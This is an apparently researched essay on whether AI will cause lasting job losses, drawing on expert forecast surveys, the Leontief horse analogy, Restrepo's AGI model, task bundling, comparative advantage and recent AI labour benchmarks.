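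The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks its own projections, which few forecasters do. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares what it projected for 2014 to 2024 with what happened. The bureau was right about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 per cent of the time. Predicting growth for every group would have been right about 82 per cent of the time, since only 4 of the 22 major groups shrank. The bureau also projected average growth of 6.5 per cent, while the actual figure was 12.9 per cent. Its errors for the major groups were about a sixth smaller than those from simply assuming that every occupation keeps its share of employment.

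Its economists tend to expect too little change. Heppner (2025) calculates in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that they have understated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. They projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 per cent, but it grew by 553 per cent.

| Forecast | Figure | What it lacks as a net forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
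| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs at high risk | Everything after exposure |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% of jobs in 21 countries | Everything after exposure |
| Blinder, 2007 | 22–29% of US jobs offshorable | Concerns offshoring; covers only what is possible |
| IMF, 2024 | 60% of jobs in rich countries affected | Everything after exposure |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity up 0.66% in ten years | Any estimate of employment |
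| Briggs, 2026 | 15 million US workers displaced in ten years | Jobs created |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 78 million more jobs by 2030 | A focus on AI, which accounts for 2 million |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026 | 5.9 million more US jobs by 2035 | A total that AI could change |

### What economists expected in early 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed survey of expert opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

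The survey's main measure was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Respondents gave one forecast that allowed for all possibilities, and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance.

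| Economists' median forecast for the US | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation, everything considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Participation if AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Participation if AI progress is rapid | About 59% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, everything considered | 5% | 5% |
| Unemployment if AI progress is rapid | 6% | 6% |

Participation was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025, and the economists expected it to fall even with slow progress, largely because the population is ageing. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by about four points in 2050, which the researchers attribute to AI and translate into roughly 10 million lost jobs. The forecast that considers everything differs from the slow-progress forecast by less than one point, or about 2.4 million people in today's population. This comparison of medians is rough, but it suggests that the typical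 economist expects AI to cause a small net loss of jobs and sees a modest chance of a large one.

The economists were very uncertain about the rapid scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their 80 per cent range for labour force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 per cent. At the bottom of that range, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

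The sample was small and may not be typical. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers showed respondents charts of past data, which may have pulled the forecasts towards historical trends. In February 2026 another of the institute's panels rated rapid progress as more likely, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

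The economists also ranked occupations by expected growth up to 2030, and their rankings were unrelated to a standard measure of exposure to AI. Economists who study the question evidently do not treat exposure as a forecast of employment.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation group METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in their respondents' forecasts by source. For economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, about 57 per cent of the variation came from each person's own uncertainty within a scenario. Another 40 per cent came from disagreement about what would happen to the workforce given the same progress in AI. Only 0.2 per cent came from disagreement about the likelihood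 of rapid progress.

That is strong evidence against Cunningham's view for these economists, but the test has weaknesses. The researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so they counted disagreements between people who expected slow progress and people who expected moderate progress as disagreements about economics. Two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may also have pictured different AI capabilities. And the survey included few people with Amodei's expectations. A typical economist and the head of an AI company probably disagree about AI itself much more than these economists do with each other.

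### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the economists Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Among them were Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026) also names the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

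The signatories say AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks "including large-scale job displacement" and possibly large gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must start now to understand these changes and steer AI towards complementing people.

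News reports rightly presented this as a warning about jobs, but it isn't a forecast. It contains no number, no probability, and no claim that displaced workers would fail to find other work. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, who have long disagreed about AI's effect on productivity, could therefore both sign it, and so could someone who accepts Solomon's assurance about the long run. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, told Guggenheim that it was too weak because it set out no principle for governments to follow. Cunningham described the state of knowledge as "driving in the fog".

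The statement is good evidence that many leading economists now consider mass displacement possible, but poor evidence that they expect it.

### What data can settle

Some of the disagreements are about facts. Within a few years, firms' records should show how much exposed work employers have automated and whether it saved them money. Productivity statistics could distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from Aghion and Bunel's highest one, because an extra percentage point a year would be noticeable, while 0.07 points would be too small to detect. Labour force participation is also easy to track, and at about 61.8 per cent in November 2026 it had already moved halfway to the economists' median forecast for 2030. If it reaches that level early, the reason could be retirement and low immigration rather than AI.

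Forecasters can accept every employment figure published so far and still disagree, because data about today's AI cannot settle what systems will be able to do in 2035. A forecaster who expects machines to learn each new task almost as soon as it appears will predict almost no jobs in new kinds of work, whatever happened after earlier inventions. One who expects physical work and personal care to remain beyond machines will predict many more.

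Other disputes are about what counts as job loss. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecasts for 2050 combine 6 per cent unemployment with 55 per cent participation, so about 52 per cent of adults would have a job, compared with 59.3 per cent today. An executive could truthfully say that economists expect unemployment to stay near its usual level even if AI advances rapidly, and a critic could cite the same survey as a forecast of 10 million lost jobs.

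"Long term" causes similar confusion. The forum's total is for 2030, Briggs's covers a decade and the survey extends to 2050, while Solomon gives no end date for his long run. Many economists would rather talk about the years between now and then. The pressing question for Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, is "How painful is it going to be?", according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

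### Are economists better forecasters than executives?

Economists have a poor record of predicting sudden change. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. In the spring of the year before each recession, the average forecast of private-sector economists predicted only five of them. This matters for AI because, if Briggs is right, employers make many of their automation layoffs in recessions.

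Economists have also misjudged what happens to displaced workers. When the United States opened up to Chinese imports, most economists expected workers who lost their jobs to move to other industries or places fairly quickly. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and employment stayed low for at least a decade in the towns with the most factories competing with those imports. National unemployment had still fallen below 5 per cent by 2006, so an executive who looked only at the national total would have overlooked the lasting damage in these towns, much as economists had.

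Economists know no more than anyone else about what AI will be able to do, and even professional forecasters have underestimated it. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

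Still, economists deserve more trust than executives on the economy as a whole. They publish their assumptions, so Arntz and her colleagues could reuse Frey and Osborne's probabilities and show how much the result depended on the method. Nobody can test Huang's remark, "complete nonsense", in the same way. Most economists also have less to gain, though some have ties to the industry. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, and Slok and Briggs work for financial firms that invest in AI or sell shares in AI companies.

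Executives are better placed than economists to predict next year's hiring at their own companies. Neither group has a record that justifies much confidence about the number of jobs in 2035, but the economists in the institute's survey at least gave a range. Their forecasts for 2030 will also be easy to score, as will those of the AI industry's staff.

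## Could AI break the historical pattern?

Employment has recovered after every earlier wave of automation, and many people conclude that it will recover after this one. Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, argued the same in October 2026, saying that "technology is routinely a net creator of jobs," according to MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs*. By his figures, the personal computer eliminated 3.5 million American jobs, such as those of clerks and typewriter makers, and created 19 million.

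The full argument needs two steps that speakers usually leave out:

1. Total employment recovered after every earlier wave of automation.
2. It recovered because displaced people moved to valuable tasks that machines could not do, or could do only at greater cost.
3. AI will leave enough tasks of this kind.
4. Employment will therefore recover again.

Historical evidence supports the claim that employment recovered after earlier technologies, though it comes from only a few separate cases. Economists broadly accept that new tasks, and those that machines left to people, were a large part of the reason. Whether AI will leave enough such tasks depends on what it will be able to do and what it will cost, and the history of looms, tractors and switchboards provides no evidence about either.

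An optimist could answer that employment has recovered in such varied circumstances that it will probably recover again, whatever AI can do. The standard counterexample is horses, which lost most of their work to engines and never regained it.

### Leontief's horses

Most nineteenth-century inventions did not put American horses out of work. Railways replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, yet the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Cars and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 only about three million horses were left. Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that an economist in the early 1900s could have dismissed worries about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy".

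The comparison of workers to horses comes from Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist. In a passage reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had on farms. In 1982 he argued that the past might be a poor guide because earlier machines had replaced muscle, while computers were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

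Leontief (1979) also noticed that in the last years of farm horses, harvests stayed about the same while the number of horses fell. Harvest per horse therefore rose, making horses look more productive just as farmers were getting rid of them. Output per worker could mislead in the same way, since it rises both when AI helps people and when AI replaces most of them.

Leontief's forecast for people has not come true. The number of Americans in work has grown by more than 60 million since 1982. He had already said in 1952 that he did not see how new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. He gave no date for his forecast, so it is as hard to disprove as Huang's assurances.

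The best-known reply to him is that people, unlike horses, can do new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, point out that railways replaced stagecoaches but also needed engineers, repairers, conductors and managers. They found that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2007 came from the faster growth of occupations with many new job titles.

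In their model, too much automation also tends to correct itself. When machines displace people, wages fall, and inventors can then make more money by creating new tasks for people than by automating further. But this correction fails if automation has become permanently easier relative to inventing new tasks, and workers' prospects then stay worse.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. In 2014 every eligible resident of Alaska received $1,884 from a fund built on the state's oil revenue, and a country could distribute the profits from robots in the same way. Such payments would address the fear of poverty, but not the loss of jobs.

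### Machines that can learn the new tasks

Anton Korinek attributes the rise in wages since the Industrial Revolution to the scarcity of labour. For most of history land was scarce, so an extra worker added little output. Industrialisation made labour scarce, because firms could build more machines but not more people to run them. Korinek thinks AI could end that scarcity, because a company that needs more labour could run more copies of the software.

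In *Anton Korinek*, an interview with Sablik (2025), Korinek said that economists have spent 200 years arguing against the lump-of-labour fallacy and find it hard to change course now that technological unemployment is a real concern for other reasons. Like Susskind, he accepts that the amount of work can grow but thinks machines could do the additional work. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, he expects mental work to lose value first and robots to reduce the value of physical work soon afterwards.

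Amodei makes a similar argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He sees "a decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts, because AI reproduces human thinking so broadly. Farmers who lost their work to machines could learn to run factory machines. But junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need much the same general abilities, so AI that can do one can probably do the others, and may also be good at whatever jobs replace them. He also notes that developers find gaps in a model's abilities and train the next model to fill them, often within months.

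The number of people employed in new kinds of work depends heavily on how quickly machines learn to do it. Suppose inventions create new kinds of work for a million people every year. If machines take 40 years to learn each kind, 40 million people will be doing such work at any time. If machines take four years, only four million will, even though new jobs appear just as fast.

A new job may not require any new abilities either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the example of prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI. A prompt engineer decides what they want, writes a request, reads the answer and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If machines can do each of these steps, combining them in a new way doesn't protect the job from automation.

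### A model in which machines can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, who co-wrote the reply to Leontief, has since worked out what would happen if people no longer had an advantage in new tasks. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, given enough computing power ("compute"). It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

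He then divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food or advancing science, unless the price of that work soars. It can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, and he suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance as examples.

Machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. The number of people is limited, so if only people did some of this work, it would hold the economy back and become more and more valuable as everything else grew. At some point it would be worth spending compute on that work, however much it took.

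From then on, a worker is worth the compute they save. Suppose one unit of compute produces $50,000 of output a year, and two units can do one worker's job. An employer will pay that worker at most $100,000, because compute would do the job for that amount. The table shows an economy with 100 such workers as compute grows.

| Units of compute | Total output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of output |
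|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $20 million | $100,000 | 50% |
| 1,800 | $100 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| 19,800 | $1 billion | $100,000 | 1% |

In the bottom row, all 100 people still have jobs at the same pay as in the top row, but output has grown fiftyfold and nearly all of it goes to whoever owns the computers. Supplementary work does not prevent this, because people keep it only as long as they cost less than the compute that would replace them.

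Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their total pay can't fall below what they earned then. But an individual whose work takes little compute to copy could still earn very little. The result fails if the AI economy can outbid workers for land or energy they need, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both.

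The model cannot predict unemployment, because it assumes that everyone works and that wages adjust. In practice, some people would refuse very low pay, and minimum wages would rule out some jobs. Restrepo's result is still consistent with the assurances about the number of jobs, but the economy in his model no longer depends on workers. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

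His limit may be far away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. On these rough numbers, workers could keep a large share of income for some time after machines had learned to do everything. Two podcast hosts who discussed the paper on Empiricrafting thought human work would probably keep labour's share above zero for centuries.

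*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work that is much harder for machines than for people, such as moving about in untidy surroundings, and this could also overturn the result. If just one essential physical task remained impossible to automate, the economy would still need people however much compute it had. That task would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, although only people able to do it would be sure to gain.

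*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different exception, checking that AI has done what people wanted. Unchecked AI work could look valuable while doing damage, so people would keep the jobs of setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability. That is plausible as long as AI makes mistakes that only people notice. If AI became better than people at checking, people's main remaining job would be accepting liability, which may not require many workers.

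### Jobs that are hard to take apart

Most current jobs are far from Restrepo's limit. Amodei gave one reason when he argued that the last 10 per cent of a job expands. According to Fortune (2026), he also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its speed.

In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain why people might keep that tenth. Their explanation depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of a job. Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* describes a model in which this difficulty determines what AI does to an occupation. When tasks are easy to separate, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over some of them and leaves the worker with a narrower job. When they are hard to separate, the bundle is strong. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* adds that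 organisations also have to allocate authority and settle conflicts. AI could draft a plan for cutting a hospital's budget, for example, but someone still has to tell the surgeons whose department will shrink.

Garicano thinks some jobs lack this protection. In a talk that Princeton summarises, he said that AI quickly takes over clean tasks whose results are easy to verify, and that the price of those tasks then collapses unless demand, regulation or a preference for human workers protects the job.

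Strong bundles may also protect some workers at their colleagues' expense. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* describes a case where the most expert job survives because its tasks belong together, while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. For example, if a senior lawyer gets first drafts from AI instead of a trainee, the senior job is safe but the trainee's is at risk. That would fit the weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

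David Autor's argument that AI could follow the historical pattern rests on expertise. In a 2024 essay, he argued that AI could let more people do work now reserved for highly trained specialists, just as nurse practitioners, who are nurses with extra training, already do some of what only doctors once did. Expertise pays when it is both needed and scarce, and new specialities have repeatedly created expertise of this kind. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, reports that Autor and Thompson found evidence for the role of expertise in wages, which rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks after computers took over both groups' routine work.

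This evidence comes from software that could do only routine work. If AI also supplies the expertise, more people may be able to do the job, but their skill will no longer be scarce. Autor's argument therefore works best where AI advises and a person still has to examine the patient or fix the boiler.

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab cautions against treating software as typical of other work. Programmers can run code to check whether it works, they adopted AI early, and they don't need a license. AI's success at coding is therefore weak evidence that it will soon do as well in nursing or sales.

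### Comparative advantage and human contact

A standard argument from trade theory, based on comparative advantage, is that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose a unit of compute can write 100 reports or provide 10 hours of care in a day, while a person can write one report or provide eight hours of care. AI is better at both, but only slightly better at care, so as long as compute is limited, it makes sense to use it for reports and leave the care to people.

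The argument is sound, but it does not guarantee a living wage. The person's eight hours of care save four-fifths of a unit of compute, so if a unit costs $10 a day, the person can earn at most $8. Korinek gave Sablik an extreme example in which a robot costs a penny a day and does everything a person can. People would then work only if they enjoyed it enough to do it for almost nothing.

Comparative advantage can also fail inside a firm. Demirer and colleagues show that a firm may give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid handovers between AI and people.

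Customers' preference for people may be a stronger protection. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) collects the evidence for it. As countries grow richer, they spend more on services, and one study attributes over three-quarters of that shift to higher incomes rather than changing prices. In experiments, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and that of AI-made art by only 21 per cent. Korinek and Suh's model includes something similar, "nostalgic jobs" such as priest and judge, which a society may keep for people even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages in the model can keep rising.

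Philip Trammell, an economist who debated the subject with Alex Imas on Patel's podcast in June 2026, is less hopeful. According to Albrecht's summary, he draws a comparison with Coca-Cola, which once had half the American soft-drink market. Many people still like it, but its share fell below 20 per cent as other drinks appeared. AI could similarly keep inventing things that compete with live concerts or meals served by waiters. Restrepo doubts that the human touch matters so much where the stakes are high, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor.

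Albrecht replies that people would become like horses only if no spending anywhere paid for human work. Suppose AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and human labour made up at least 30 per cent of the cost of the rest. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending, which Albrecht regards as a minimum rather than a forecast. But this is a very weak test for the optimists' case, since even horses would have passed it in 1960, when there were still three million of them. Korinek puts workers' current share of income at roughly two-thirds. If it fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow about fifteenfold for their total pay to stay the same.

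### How much work AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

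That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and any claim that AI can do only isolated tasks is now out of date. But a freelance project is unusually easy to hand over, a weak bundle in Garicano and colleagues' terms, because the client has already separated it from the rest of the business and described what to deliver.

Epoch AI, a research group, got a more sobering result when it tested six recent models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. An employer could still use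 work of that quality to do more with fewer people if someone corrected it.

Experts expect AI to take decades to outperform people in all mainly non-physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every such occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before Fable 5.2's result. AI could also cause lasting job losses before it meets such a demanding standard, while it is still worse than the best tax lawyers or has yet to master the last few occupations.

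In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than the technology will. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. This fits the difference between the freelance projects and Epoch's research tasks.

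Slow organisations delay job losses, but new companies can start with AI and few employees and take customers from them. Chicago Booth Review also reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than any earlier technology with comparable data, including the personal computer and the internet. The three researchers' argument is a good reason to doubt Amodei's five-year forecast, but a weaker reason to expect employment to hold up in the long run, because job losses that happen slowly can still be permanent.

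### Why speed matters

Workers in two economies that end up with the same technology can fare very differently during the transition. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation, which takes over tasks, and investment, which provides the machines workers need to be productive.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and enough machines to do the work of another 400, and production requires every task in fixed proportions. If machines can do 80 per cent of the tasks, the remaining 20 per cent keep all 100 workers busy. Firms can't do without them, so wages are high. Then suppose machines become able to do 90 per cent of the tasks before firms have built more of them. The remaining tasks need only 50 people. The other 50 have to compete with machines, and because those workers could also take the first 50 people's jobs, everyone's wage falls to what a machine costs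 for the same work. Once firms have built enough machines to do the work of 900 people, the remaining 10 per cent of tasks need all 100 workers, and wages recover.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year | They rise for ever, roughly as in the past century |
| AI can do everything within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse |
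| AI can do everything within 5 years | They collapse much sooner |
| A sudden burst of automation, with many hard tasks left over | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

The last scenario matters most for the executives' assurances. Anyone who promised a recovery would be right in the end, but workers could first spend years on low pay, even if machines never learned to do everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also concludes that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

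Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation on the way to AGI could greatly benefit workers, although society would give up a growing share of its output. Their results depend on the assumed mix of easy and hard tasks, which nobody has measured.

Speed also affects whether retraining is worthwhile. A 45-year-old bookkeeper who spends three years becoming a financial adviser needs that job to last for perhaps 20 years. If AI might take it over in five, it may be sensible not to retrain, and the new jobs would then be harder to fill even if there were plenty. Restrepo finds that abrupt losses are most likely when compute is plentiful and automation depends on new software. Employers then adopt each advance as soon as it works, and a worker's pay drops suddenly when software can do the last of their tasks. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to change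 jobs.

### Better or cheaper

Optimists and pessimists can accept the same history but disagree about whether there will still be enough valuable tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

If people remain better than machines at something essential, their pay can rise with the economy, as it did for most of the past century. If they are only cheaper, they can still have jobs, but they can't earn more than a machine would cost to do the same work. An assurance about the number of jobs could therefore come true even if people were only cheaper, but a promise that displaced workers will find comparable work will hold only if at least most of them are better than machines at something essential.

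Evidence on this could arrive well before 2050. Millet's example of a job that AI has created is the forward-deployed engineer, whom a software company sends to adapt its product to a customer's business. The job combines programming, which AI does well, with learning how an unfamiliar company works and persuading its staff to change their habits. If people still do most of this work in 2030, at good pay and in growing numbers, the optimists will have an example of a new task that AI did not quickly learn. If AI agents have taken it over by then, the number of new job titles AI creates will be a poor guide to how many jobs will last.
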